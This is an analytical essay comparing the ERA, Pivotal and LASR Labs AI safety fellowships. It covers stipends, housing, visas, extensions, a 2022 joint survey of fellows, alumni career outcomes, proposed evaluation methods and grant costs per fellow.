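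ERA's fellows have their own desks in central Cambridge. In 2024 they were based at the Meridian Office, alongside the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and some independent projects, according to a former research manager who commented on ERA's plans that year. The office has fewer AI safety organizations than LISA, but it is close to the university. LISA invited 30 fellows from ERA's AI and biosecurity programs to a dinner in London, with seating based on what people were working on. LISA's *Dine & Align* records 61 guests. ERA had struggled to arrange this kind of event in August 2023.

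### Meals, computing, visas and rent

All three programs pay a stipend and cover other expenses. The table lists the support each one has advertised. Entries refer to the round in the heading unless they name another.

| Support | ERA, winter 2027 | Pivotal, summer 2026 | LASR Labs, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | During working hours | Weekdays | Food provided |
| Travel | To and from Cambridge | Travel support | Flights |
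| Housing | Advice on renting | £2,000 for people not already in London | Not stated |
| Computing | A budget, amount not stated | A budget; £2,500 or more in early 2026 | Not stated |
| Visa | Sponsorship and costs | Advice and financial help (2024) | Support through the Government Authorised Exchange route |

The computing budget pays for rented chips or for access to commercial AI models. If a suitable chip cost £2 an hour, £2,500 would rent one for 1,250 hours, or most of a nine-week program. That is plenty for experiments on a small open-weight model but far too little to train a large one, so the budget limits which technical questions a fellow can reasonably study. A governance fellow may hardly use the budget.

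Visas are more complicated, and the programs have used different routes. According to Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), fellows planning to stay for no more than six months could enter Britain as visitors under the rules for academics, though some nationalities needed a visa. Pivotal helped and contributed money, but fellows were responsible for getting the documents. It recommended carrying the invitation letter, which states the stipend, along with proof of accommodation and a return ticket.

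Even this careful guide was confusing in places. It suggested hotel bookings as proof of accommodation, then listed them among documents that are of little use in a visa application. Pivotal warned that the guide wasn't a legal document and might contain mistakes, and fellows should check the current government rules.

LASR Labs supports participants under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a temporary work route for people who come to Britain for approved training, work experience or research. The route requires a sponsor. ERA also sponsors visas. For the round that ends on March 26, 2027, it asks that passports be valid until at least September 26, six months later.

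Housing at ERA has changed the most. ERA once housed its fellows together in a Cambridge college, and still offered free accommodation shared with other fellows for the round that began in February 2026. Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice for students in Egypt, lists this accommodation and pay at a rate of £34,125 a year. For winter 2027, fellows must find and pay for their own rooms, although ERA still promised lodging on its homepage when it first advertised that round.

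The old pay came to about £656 a week, and the new stipend is £1,000. The extra £344 a week comes to nearly £1,500 a month for rent. Many fellows should be able to find a room in a shared house for less than that and come out ahead, and those who already live in Cambridge clearly gain. Fellows from abroad have a harder time, because they may need to pay a deposit before the first stipend arrives and find a landlord who will accept a ten-week tenancy.

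The money also can't replace living with other fellows. Fellows who share a house keep talking about their projects in the evening without anyone organizing it, and the 2023 fellows valued each other above almost everything else ERA provided. ERA now employs a community associate and arranges pub trips, punting, quiz nights and walks. These will help, but fellows renting rooms across town have to choose to attend.

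### Extensions

Eight or nine weeks is short for research, and many fellows finish with a promising result and experiments they haven't run. Pivotal's extensions provide funding, mentoring and office space for up to six months, almost three times the length of its nine-week core program in summer 2026.

Most fellows who want an extension seem to get one, though the published figures measure different things. In November 2025, Häberli and Tilman wrote that about 70 percent of recent fellows had continued on extensions. An advertisement for the same round at Harvard FAS Career Services gives 70 percent as the share of extension applicants who continued. In April 2026, Häberli and colleagues reported that about 90 percent of extension applications in the latest cohort had succeeded.

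The rise from 70 to 90 percent may mean that Pivotal approved more applications for extensions, or it may just reflect a switch from counting all fellows to counting applicants. In a hypothetical cohort of 25 where 20 fellows apply to continue, 90 percent of applicants is 18 people. Seventy percent of the whole cohort is almost the same number, 17 or 18, while 70 percent of applicants is only 14. Either way, getting an extension is far easier than getting into the fellowship.

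ERA's Research Scholars program offers its best fellows full-time, funded posts of six months or more. ERA also tells applicants that it grants short extensions in select cases, which may come with extra money. It doesn't say how many people get either, but it describes the posts as a reward for top fellows, so an applicant can't count on one the way a Pivotal fellow reasonably might. LASR Labs doesn't advertise an extension, but it reports that many alumni keep working with their supervisors.

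The best evidence on what an extension adds comes from MATS. In spring 2024, 36 of its participants continued for four months after a ten-week core program, nearly half of them at LISA. Almost all had applied because they felt they had only just gained momentum and were far from publishable results. During the extension they had fewer events and less time with mentors, and research managers became more useful. Everyone worked full time and nobody dropped out, though some struggled with motivation.

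About 75 percent of the MATS fellows who received extensions published something, if blog posts and code count. MATS gives conflicting figures for peer-reviewed work. It says in one place that 57 percent of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57 percent of those who published got into a conference, which would be only 43 percent of the group. The follow-up survey had 18 respondents. MATS also chose these fellows partly for their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their plans, so they would probably have published more than the others even without the extra months. Their own account of needing more time is more convincing than the percentages, and it should apply at least as strongly to fellows who had only eight or nine weeks.

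A nine-week fellowship with a six-month extension lasts about eight months, but a visitor can stay in Britain for only six. Under the arrangements in Pivotal's 2024 guide, a foreign fellow would have had to do part of a full extension elsewhere or find another way to stay. The six-month limit was still a reason for MATS to favor London, since visitors to the United States can typically stay for only three months.

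### What fits into the time

The programs differ most clearly in person-weeks, the number of people on a project multiplied by its length in weeks. In the table, a six-month extension counts as 26 weeks, and each fellow at ERA or Pivotal is treated as working alone.

| Program and round | People | Core weeks | Person-weeks in core | With a six-month extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer 2023 | 1 | 8 | 8 | – |
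| ERA, winter 2027 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 35 |
| Pivotal, from January 2027 | 1 | 15 or more | 15 or more | – |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 3–4 | 13 | 39–52 | – |

A LASR Labs team has at least four times as much combined working time in its core program as a Pivotal fellow had in summer 2026. This largely explains why LASR Labs can require a paper from everyone while the other programs accept a brief or a report. A Pivotal fellow with a full extension has nearly as much working time as a LASR Labs team of three, but over eight months instead of three.

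Person-weeks aren't fully interchangeable, because four people lose time coordinating and can't make a long training run finish sooner. A fellow on an extension has time to wait for a mentor's comments, present early results, and rewrite a paper after reviewers reject it. The extra months may matter even more for a governance project. Someone advising a regulator has little control over when it opens a consultation, and an eight-week fellow may finish a good brief before anyone needs it.

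ERA's move from eight weeks to ten is modest by comparison. It returned the program to the length CERI had in 2022 and gives the engineer perhaps one more round of experiments. Pivotal's move from nine weeks to at least 15 adds more time and also lets fellows plan. Previously, someone with a job might ask for nine weeks' leave, then learn near the end whether to ask for another six months. Pivotal now commits money for the longer period before it has seen any work, but it was already approving about 90 percent of extensions.

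## What a joint survey of three programs found in 2022

In the summer of 2022, CERI in Cambridge, CHERI in Switzerland and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran similar fellowships and asked their fellows the same questions in the Joint ERI Survey (an ERI is an existential risk initiative). The survey provided better evidence for choosing a program's length, format and role for mentors, which programs usually decide from their own experience alone. The idea came from a conversation between the survey's author and Naomi Nederlof of CHERI at a conference in London, and people from all three programs agreed on the questions.

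| | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Fellows | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Format | About a third in person, the rest remote, with a shared week planned for July | Remote, except for the first week, the last weekend and optional meetings | In person, living in one college and sharing an office |
| Fellows' own share of the project idea | Under half for nearly everyone | No pattern reported | Over half for most |
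| Stipend | $7,500 | About $6,000 | About $7,060 |

### Who answered

The programs asked fellows to fill in a form at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least once and 50 completed the last form. Only 20 completed all three, although the programs set time aside for the forms and some sent several reminders. The total may be slightly lower than 78, since SERI's details add up to 28 fellows in one place and 33 in another.

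The author feared that fellows would hold back if they could be identified by their program, subject and gender. Each fellow therefore made up a code from pieces of personal information and entered it on every form. Two pairs of fellows had matching codes, so the author had to discard four sets of answers. Two matches among 68 people is about what one would expect if there were only about 1,100 equally likely codes. Random six-digit numbers would almost certainly have avoided the matches, provided that fellows didn't lose them.

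Other fellows skipped a form or couldn't reproduce their code. Only 25 of the 50 final answers could be linked to one from the start of the program, and 29 to one from the middle. Findings about how individual fellows changed over the summer therefore rest on about a third of the fellows. Because only the last form asked which program a fellow was in, the answers of anyone who skipped it couldn't be assigned to a program.

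### Career plans

Fellows estimated the chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 80% at the start and didn't measurably rise.

The author suggested that the average had little room to rise. This is probably part of the explanation, but a program that halved its fellows' remaining doubt would still have moved the average to 0.9. It seems more likely that CERI and SERI mostly admitted people who had already made up their minds. A program shouldn't take credit for these fellows' commitment, though the summer may still have given them contacts or practice they needed.

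CHERI had deliberately admitted some newcomers. Its fellows started about one standard deviation below the others, and their estimates changed more. Four CHERI fellows rated themselves much less likely to pursue such a career by the end, while another had the largest increase in any of the programs. For a newcomer, a research fellowship is partly a test of fit, and finding out in eight weeks that the work doesn't suit them takes much less time than finding out during a PhD.

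The organizer of the University of Chicago's program reported a clearer change. About two-thirds of its fellows that summer were new to effective altruism or existential risk, and those who hadn't known about existential risk came to think that work on it was far more important. Many also wrote that they now intended to work on it. Chicago was already using its own form when its organizer heard of the joint survey, so the figures aren't comparable, but they are consistent with CHERI's.

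Fellows also wrote what they would have done without a place in the program. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, something unrelated to their career, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. So the programs mostly weren't taking people away from other work on existential risk. But a fellow who would otherwise have spent the summer on holiday gained a lot more research time than one who was planning an independent project.

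Fellows did change their opinion of climate change, which they ranked lower among the greatest existential risks at the end of the programs than at the start. They ranked AI first both times. ERA dropped climate change as a subject two years later.

### Remote and in-person fellows

The clearest differences in the survey are between fully remote fellows and those who attended in person for all or part of the summer. Remote fellows felt comfortable asking about 4 people in their program for a career favor, such as an introduction or advice on an application, compared with about 10 for fellows who attended in person. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with fewer others (2, compared with about 5) and felt much less part of a community.

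Having fewer people to meet doesn't explain this, because most remote fellows must have been at SERI, which had the largest cohort. Four people would be an eighth of a SERI fellow's 32 colleagues, while ten would be half of a CHERI fellow's.

CHERI wanted to know whether meeting in person for part of the program would give fellows most of the benefits of being together throughout. It apparently did for contacts and sense of community. Partly in-person fellows did about as well on both as those who shared an office all summer, although CHERI guaranteed only one week and one weekend together.

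Being together all summer did seem to make the program more fun. Fellows generally rated their enjoyment at 8 to 9 out of 10, and CERI's average was about a point higher than the others'. Fully in-person fellows also gave higher ratings, by a similar margin, but they were largely the same people as CERI's fellows. CERI's fellows also lived in a Cambridge college and mostly worked on their own ideas, so it's unclear from the survey which of these made the difference. SERI was the only program with a fairly even split between remote, partly in-person and fully in-person fellows, which would mean at most about 11 people in each group.

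Remote participants may also differ from in-person participants in ways that affect how many friends they make. MATS found that participants who worked remotely during its spring 2024 extension did so mainly for visa-related and personal reasons. Someone with a sick parent or a second job would probably make fewer friends even if they attended in person.

Still, later evidence agrees with the survey. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS participant gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators, and remote participants gained fewer. Only five of the 63 participants were remote throughout, so this is weak evidence on its own. Participants in the 2024 extension also asked research managers to do more to connect remote people with others. Talks seem to work better remotely than networking does, and ERA thought its remote fellows in 2023 got a lot out of its events.

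The Swiss program dropped the format that had done so well and made the following summer's fellowship fully in person (CHERI, 2023). The main European programs are now almost entirely in person. A shared office has other benefits, but the survey gives little evidence that more weeks together add many contacts. ERA's decision to stop housing its fellows also seems less harmful, because most of CHERI's fellows got to know each other without sharing a house for the summer.

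Women made up between 14 and 30 percent of fellows, depending on the program, and were especially rare in technical AI safety. They enjoyed the programs as much as men did, felt equally at home, and could ask as many people for favors. With so few women in the sample, though, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Mentors, project ideas and teams

Nearly all fellows found their mentors pleasant to deal with. Ratings of how useful the mentors were had two peaks, as if there were one group of very helpful mentors and another of mediocre ones. According to the survey write-up, the question's wording may have caused this. The scale ran from 1, "not very useful," to 10, "extremely useful," so a fellow with a fairly unhelpful mentor could have chosen anything from 1 to 4.

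The two groups may still be real. When MATS surveyed its alumni, the mentors who had provided less value generally had very little time for their participants or less mentoring experience. A mentor who cancels half the calls is much less helpful than one who reads every draft, so a program with some of each would get ratings like these.

Fellows also divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their mentor and other people. Almost every SERI fellow claimed less than half the credit, while most CERI fellows claimed more than half. A clear minority got their idea mainly from someone other than their mentor.

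Despite this difference, SERI and CERI fellows were both overrepresented among those who gave their mentors 10 out of 10 for usefulness and friendliness. Fellows can evidently be very happy with a mentor who gives them a question or with one who helps them develop their own, which is some evidence that neither arrangement is bad for fellows in general. The survey didn't assess the projects, so it doesn't show which arrangement produces better research.

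Few fellows worked in teams, but none of those who did thought they would have been more productive or had more fun alone. Many who worked alone thought a team would have increased their output and enjoyment, while many others had mixed feelings or no strong preference. The author concluded that more fellows should work in teams.

I would put this a little less strongly if the report were written in the first person. It would be fairer to conclude that more fellows should have the option.

 

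People who work in a team have often chosen to, or have at least chosen their teammates. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, whose joint work on DNA screening appears in CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), had a question that divided naturally between two people. A fellow assigned to work with three strangers might be less enthusiastic. Asking fellows at LASR Labs, which now puts everyone into teams, would be a good way to find out.

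The form also asked which parts of the program had been most valuable. Fellows could tick several, and the author split each fellow's vote equally among them. Networking, learning to do research, and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs ranked highest, but becoming a stronger candidate for industry jobs did not. Similarly, 82 percent of MATS alumni said their peers had provided a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72 percent for mentors.

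### Learning research without feeling more able to do it

Fellows said that learning to do research was among the most valuable things they got from the summer, but they rated their comfort with undertaking a significant research project no higher at the end than at the start, on a scale of 1 to 10. A commenter asked how both could be true, and the author agreed that it was confusing.

Part of the answer is that many fellows became slightly more comfortable while a few became much less so, which the average doesn't show. If 15 of 25 fellows went up by one point, five stayed the same and five fell by three points, the average wouldn't change, even though most fellows felt more able than before.

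The sample was also small. If the changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average for 25 people would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The survey could then have missed a real improvement of half a point, but probably not one of 1.5 points.

The commenter wondered whether most fellows had already been comfortable with research. Many had, and someone who starts at 9 can't improve much. Comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting a nonprofit, rose more than comfort with research at all three programs, as one would expect if fellows had started lower on that scale. The author thought young people might just become a bit more confident about everything over a summer. Both explanations could be right, but neither accounts for the fellows whose confidence dropped sharply.

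Those fellows may have raised their standards. A student who has written only term papers might rate themselves 8 at the start. After a summer of missing data and failed experiments, the same student has a better idea of what a long project involves and chooses 6, despite having learned a good deal. Some MATS participants also rated their skills lower at the end of the winter 2023–24 program than at the start. MATS suggested that they had realized how incomplete their earlier understanding was, and noted that people's self-ratings vary from day to day.

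That winter, MATS used a scale with clearly defined points, and it showed more improvement, as we would expect if standards were the problem. For technical skill, 5 meant an average researcher in the field and 10 meant world class. For research taste, 8 meant someone who could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Participants' average ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste, 1.25 for their account of how their work would reduce risk, and 1.93 for knowledge of the field.

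This supports the explanation, though not conclusively, since MATS is a different program with more experienced participants. More than a quarter of them had a PhD or were working toward one, while most of CERI's fellows in 2022 were undergraduates. MATS participants may simply have improved more.

The author also raised the less flattering possibility that fellows didn't improve much but wanted to believe they had. Fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 on average, where 5 was what they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. This small difference may not reflect a real advantage over an internship, because the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, and fellows who had no idea and chose something in the middle would have averaged nearly the same. Some had probably never done an academic internship and had to imagine one.

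Other ratings that people give only at the end of a program have the same weakness. In summer 2023, MATS participants gave 7.2 out of 10 for how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. That rating may be accurate, but it may also be too high, because few people like to conclude that they wasted a summer.

The commenter and the author agreed that the next step was to ask mentors. MATS did this halfway through its winter program, and mentors tended to rate participants higher than participants rated themselves. This suggests that participants didn't overrate their own skill, but the mentors had chosen them and may have been generous. A single rating also can't show whether anyone improved.

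Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. MATS had ten alumni mark participants' research plans against a written rubric, and the median score was 76 out of 100. A program could have fellows write a short plan in the first week and another in the last, then have both marked by people who didn't know which was which. This would show whether the plans had improved without relying on self-reports.

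The two questions also measure different things. A fellow can call learning to do research the most valuable part of a program without having learned very much, if the other parts were worth less. Another commenter suggested asking what percentage of the value came from each part, which would help. The question about comfort concerned a project lasting at least a year that would require fellows to come up with significant ideas of their own, and eight or ten weeks on a single question is limited practice for that.

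My reading would be that the results conflict less than they seem to.

Most fellows probably learned about as much as they would have in a decent internship, but a few found research harder than they had expected, and the author worried that some of them had become demotivated or burned out. Those few deserve more attention than the average does, because Aldred describes CERI's fellowship as a research training program. Research skills were also the weaker part of ERA's training the following summer.

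### What has changed, and the lack of a second survey

The survey's author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but didn't run the fellowship day to day. CERI scored highest on enjoyment. There was little room for the author's involvement to bias those scores, because fellows chose the numbers themselves. The author had more discretion when categorizing written answers, such as those about career plans and what fellows would otherwise have done.

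The author also published results unflattering to CERI. One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours, half of a ten-week program, to organizational problems. The same fellow rated the gain in research skills at 1 out of 10 but enjoyment at 7 out of 10. The author admitted that the question about lost hours was badly worded, but the two ratings are a useful warning against treating enjoyment as a sign of learning.

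A bigger worry is that more than a third of fellows skipped the last form. Those who had lost interest or were struggling were probably less likely to fill it in. If so, the true averages for enjoyment and skill gain are somewhat lower than the published ones.

The programs' subjects, matching arrangements and typical fellows have changed since 2022. The finding about remote fellows probably still holds, because it depends on how people get to know each other. The figures for career plans and research skills are less likely to apply to a software engineer with ten years' experience.

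No second round of the joint survey seems to have followed, although the author and several commenters hoped for one. The closest later work came from the funder Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 in which it asked a few hundred people what had influenced their careers. Most already worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Surveys like these can identify programs that helped people who stayed in the field, but they miss most people who attended a program and then left.

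The programs' own surveys are hard to compare. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 programs, including ERA and LASR Labs, had published about their results. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The 2022 survey did better than most of them on this point because it reported how many people answered each form.

A new joint survey could draw on far more people. In the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programs in 2026. Programs could give each fellow a random code at the start and keep a sealed copy, so that the first and last forms could be linked. Even if only one fellow in ten completed both forms, the survey would produce at least 200 linked pairs of answers, eight times as many as in 2022. That would be enough to compare remote with in-person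 fellows, or teams with individuals, within the same program.

If a few people account for most of a program's value, even a much larger survey could miss what matters most, because an average taken in the last week can't identify them. MATS thought it plausible that one to five participants were responsible for most of the impact of its summer 2023 program, and that identifying them would take 3 to 12 months.

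## What alumni do afterwards and what a place costs

LASR Labs publishes the most impressive career figure of the three main programs. In its call for applications for winter 2027, it writes that 90 percent of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security." Their employers include UK AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities, the European Union's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving. Other alumni are doing safety research as PhD students.

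LASR Labs doesn't say how many alumni it counted, when, or how. Its 90 percent figure could include people who took a six-month contract in the field and then left, and may or may not include PhD students. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found the figure only in recruitment posts and found no retrospective or impact report from LASR Labs.

The program's papers are easier to check. LASR Labs had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, presumably including the one on feature absorption. One of the three got an oral presentation, which few accepted papers do. Another team won a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year. This is a very good record for a program whose cohorts, according to Thomas-Walters, have 12 to 16 people, or about four teams. The teams do strong research, though a supervisor with a good idea might have found other people to carry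 it out.

By spring 2026, Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including the rounds it ran as CHERI, but it doesn't give a success rate. Some alumni had gone to UK AISI, GovAI, Google DeepMind, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy or Anthropic's fellowship, and others had started PhDs at universities such as Oxford and Stanford. A few had founded organizations, including PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. This list doesn't show how many alumni went to each organization or what the rest are doing.

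Pivotal's fellows rated the program 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it. Its net promoter score was 64, which is the percentage of fellows who answered 9 or 10 to the recommendation question minus the percentage who answered 6 or less. For the 15 fellows of 2024, Pivotal Research reported higher scores of 9.17, 9.33 and 88. The 24-point fall looks worse than it is, because six people in a cohort of 25 could cause it by answering 8 instead of 9. Some of the 2024 fellows probably skipped the survey, since 15 whole-number ratings can't average 9.17. Pivotal takes the scores "seriously but not too seriously," because a program could easily game them and they don't measure research impact.

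ERA has the largest total, but that total covers more than the fellowship. Since 2021, ERA has supported over 200 researchers from more than 30 countries "through our programmes". In September 2025, ERA's hiring document *Join the Team* put the total at over 120, including people supported through conferences. The two AI cohorts of 2026 added 50 people, so other programs, such as the biosecurity fellowship, probably account for most of the remaining increase.

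ERA names 27 of its 200 alumni as working on risks from AI, and lists four of them at GovAI and three at UK AISI. It calls the list a spotlight on some of its alumni. At least one entry is out of date, because the list gives Claire Dennis's employer as GovAI, while the profile above it gives Dennis's current employer as Microsoft.

ERA's only estimate for alumni as a whole dates from summer 2023, when the program had completed two rounds. ERA thought roughly 80 percent were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including community building, and roughly 60 percent were doing direct research. It based this on "some personal contact and rough googling." Most of these alumni were still studying for degrees, so many had yet to choose a career. ERA had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field, citing a lack of evidence.

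Neither ERA nor Pivotal Research seems to have published a full evaluation. In its 2023 alumni stories, ERA mentioned an in-house impact evaluation that it "might publish". Pivotal promised a more detailed retrospective on its 2024 cohort within weeks.

The best outside evidence is *Where do AI safety fellows go*, in which Chris Clay reviewed 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, mostly on LinkedIn. They included 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal, but none from LASR Labs. About 80 percent of alumni across the nine fellowships were working in AI safety. Clay judged this quickly, partly with AI tools and without formally defining AI safety work, and called the result directional.

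### Why these figures don't measure the programs' effect

Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't list a fellowship on LinkedIn. If they covered half, the true share in AI safety could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of the missing alumni work in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them do. If they covered a third, the range would be 27 to 93 percent. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is probably below 80 percent because, as a commenter on Clay's post pointed out, someone who has left AI safety for a bank has little reason to mention the fellowship.

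The share of alumni working in the field also depends on what counts as such work. Among the ERA alumni in Clay's data, 17 of 84, or 20 percent, did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 11 percent across all nine programs. Another fellowship may be a sensible next step, but it is temporary and doesn't show that anyone will hire the person. Two programs can also count the same career as a success. Catherine Brewer went from the Cambridge fellowship to one at GovAI and later to Coefficient Giving, and it is hard to say how much credit each program deserves.

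Even a complete count with a strict definition would not show how much the program changed alumni's careers, because it may select people who would have done this work anyway. In the joint 2022 survey, fellows put their chance of a long career in reducing existential risk at about 80 percent at the very start of the summer. A year later, ERA estimated that about 80 percent of its alumni were still doing relevant work. If the fellows predicted their own careers well, ERA would have found the same percentage even if the program had changed nothing.

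MATS has a similar problem. In its alumni survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to enter the field anyway. In 2023, ERA considered fellows a success if they stayed in the field or discovered that other valuable work suited them better, and it asked whether it could reliably tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes."

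When an alumnus joins UK AISI, the field gains less if UK AISI would otherwise have hired someone just as good. To take an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the program. If equally good candidates would have filled 20 of the other 30 jobs, the program has added only ten people's work, despite a placement rate of 90 percent.

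The effect might be larger than this example suggests. Rejected candidates may do useful work elsewhere, and small organizations sometimes create a job because they have met the right person. Employers also save time when they treat a place on a program as a sign of ability. Thomas-Walters accepted this last point and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

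### Fellows who say the program changed their direction

The best evidence for the programs comes from fellows' specific stories. Sarah, who worked on nuclear risk in Cambridge, later heard from staff at CSER and the nonprofit ALLFED about a joint project, and thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. Ximena, who studied disaster risk, said that arguing with people who held different views had shown that someone with that background could contribute something new to the field of existential risk. One of Pivotal's 2024 fellows, who was working on a startup and about to join GovAI's winter fellowship, wrote that the program had shifted their career.

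Iyngkarran Kumar made an even stronger claim, that it was "highly likely" Kumar would not have had the same job without ERA. But Kumar had already spent two years of a degree learning about existential risk from AI, run a reading group on it and written a dissertation on interpretability. The fellowship may well have led to that particular job, at an institute that forecasts the effects of AI, but it seems much less likely that Kumar would otherwise have left the field.

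These accounts are more persuasive when they name a connection that would not otherwise have existed than when they praise the program in general. Sarah's account names one. ERA and Pivotal also chose whom to quote. ERA warned that its six stories weren't proof of impact or a representative sample, and it included one that was less clear-cut. Charlie, who had studied whether protests could slow down AI, was unsure about staying in the area, though work on existential risk now seemed "a much more viable route."

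MATS asked the same question more systematically in a survey of its alumni, which 46 percent answered. Of the respondents, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining those two answers makes the number hard to interpret, because "possibly" could apply to almost any publication. Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Only 8 percent thought the program had made their publication much better.

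Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the point of the program is to get strong people into AI safety as fast as possible, including some who would have entered the field eventually. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, an extra half-year of a good researcher's work could be very valuable. But a program that relies on this argument should report how many months it saves, and none of the three European programs does.

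### Applicants just above and just below the line

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. ERA, for example, interviewed 80 people in 2023 and accepted 31, so it has scores for 49 people it seriously considered and turned down. The weakest fellows and the strongest rejected applicants should be very similar. If many more of those fellows are working in AI safety 18 months later, the program is probably the reason.

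Thomas-Walters proposes a formal version called regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in outcomes at the score where admission begins. It works only if small score differences near that cutoff mean little, which is probably true. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers on two occasions. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The researcher had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average."

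This comparison is difficult because the groups are small. Suppose a program compares its ten lowest-ranked fellows with the ten highest-ranked rejected applicants, and finds that seven of the fellows and five of the rejected applicants work in AI safety. If the program made no difference and everyone had a 50% chance of working in the field, the fellows would still lead by at least two about a quarter of the time.

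To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of fellows and near misses who end up in the field. The table assumes that half of the near misses do.

| Near misses in AI safety | Fellows in AI safety | People needed in each group |
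|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 384 |

With ten people on each side per round, a program that runs twice a year would need four and a half years to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs together could detect it in 18 months, although ten people would be most of a LASR Labs cohort. Detecting a difference of ten points, which could still be worth paying for, would take the three programs together more than six years. A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it must also estimate how outcomes rise with the score.

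The programs could use past applicants instead of waiting for new ones. By spring 2025, ERA and Pivotal had already chosen fellows for about ten rounds under their various names, enough for roughly 100 people on each side. Thomas-Walters notes that LinkedIn and conference proceedings would supply most of the outcome data, so nobody would need to answer a survey. A program would need fresh consent from past applicants or another legal basis for using their scores, and it should fix its definitions before anyone looks at the results.

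A bigger complication is that good applicants apply to several programs. Someone who just misses a place at ERA may get one at Pivotal or MATS, so the comparison would partly be between one fellowship and another. If a third of the near misses found an equally good place elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points would look like 13, and each group would need about 200 people instead of 90. The researchers would have to record who joined another program, and Clay's method could do this reasonably well.

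None of these programs has a single, strict admissions cutoff, either. ERA followed its 2023 ranking only roughly, and Pivotal's applicants compete for particular mentors, so each mentor has a separate cutoff. A lottery among applicants near the cutoff would avoid this problem. Kidd objects that MATS mentors are volunteers who insist on the strongest fellows, and the same might be true at Pivotal. A lottery would be easier at ERA, which finds mentors only after making offers.

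A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, raised another objection. By the commenter's rough estimate, the top three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing applicants near the admissions cutoff doesn't measure a program's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters, replying to a different commenter with a similar worry, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is true of getting a job, but less true of starting an organization. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which now employs some of these programs' alumni, wouldn't exist without MATS. One such case could be worth more than a whole cohort of ordinary placements. The near-miss test is therefore better for deciding whether to add ten places than for deciding whether a program should exist.

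It also can't show whether someone else would have filled the job. To find out, a program could ask the employer at the time of hiring who the other finalists were and what would have happened if the alumnus hadn't applied. Answering would take each hiring manager a few minutes, and with 20 or 30 answers a program would know far more about displacement than it does now.

### What a place costs

Most of the money on record comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its first grant to the Cambridge fellowship was for the summer of 2022, according to *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* by Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes the grant for the 2023 round, and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research* lists the November 2024 grant to Pivotal, the London program.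 In the table, that grant is assumed to have paid for both of Pivotal's 2025 rounds.

| Grant | Amount | Fellows | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERI, 2022 | $509,543 | 24 | About $21,200 |
| ERA, 2023 | £661,720 | 31 | About £21,300 |
| ERA, 2024 | £611,738 | Not stated | – |
| Pivotal, November 2024 | £686,000 | 38 | About £18,100 |
| ERA, 2025 | £1,876,458 | Not stated | – |

In 2022 the stipend was about $7,060, a third of the grant per fellow. Housing, food, office space and staff account for most of the rest. The grant per fellow-week rose from about $2,100 in 2022 to $3,300 in 2023. This increase is larger than it looks from the original figures, because the 2023 figure is in pounds and covers eight weeks instead of ten. ERA was setting up a new organization at the time and employed seven research managers, so some of this money probably also helped later rounds.

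The £21,300 leaves out mentors' and applicants' time, the summer jobs that some fellows gave up, and any money ERA may have received from other donors. A mentor who talked to a fellow for an hour a week spent at least eight hours doing so. Applicants may have spent nearly 4,300 hours on the form, or about 140 hours for every place.

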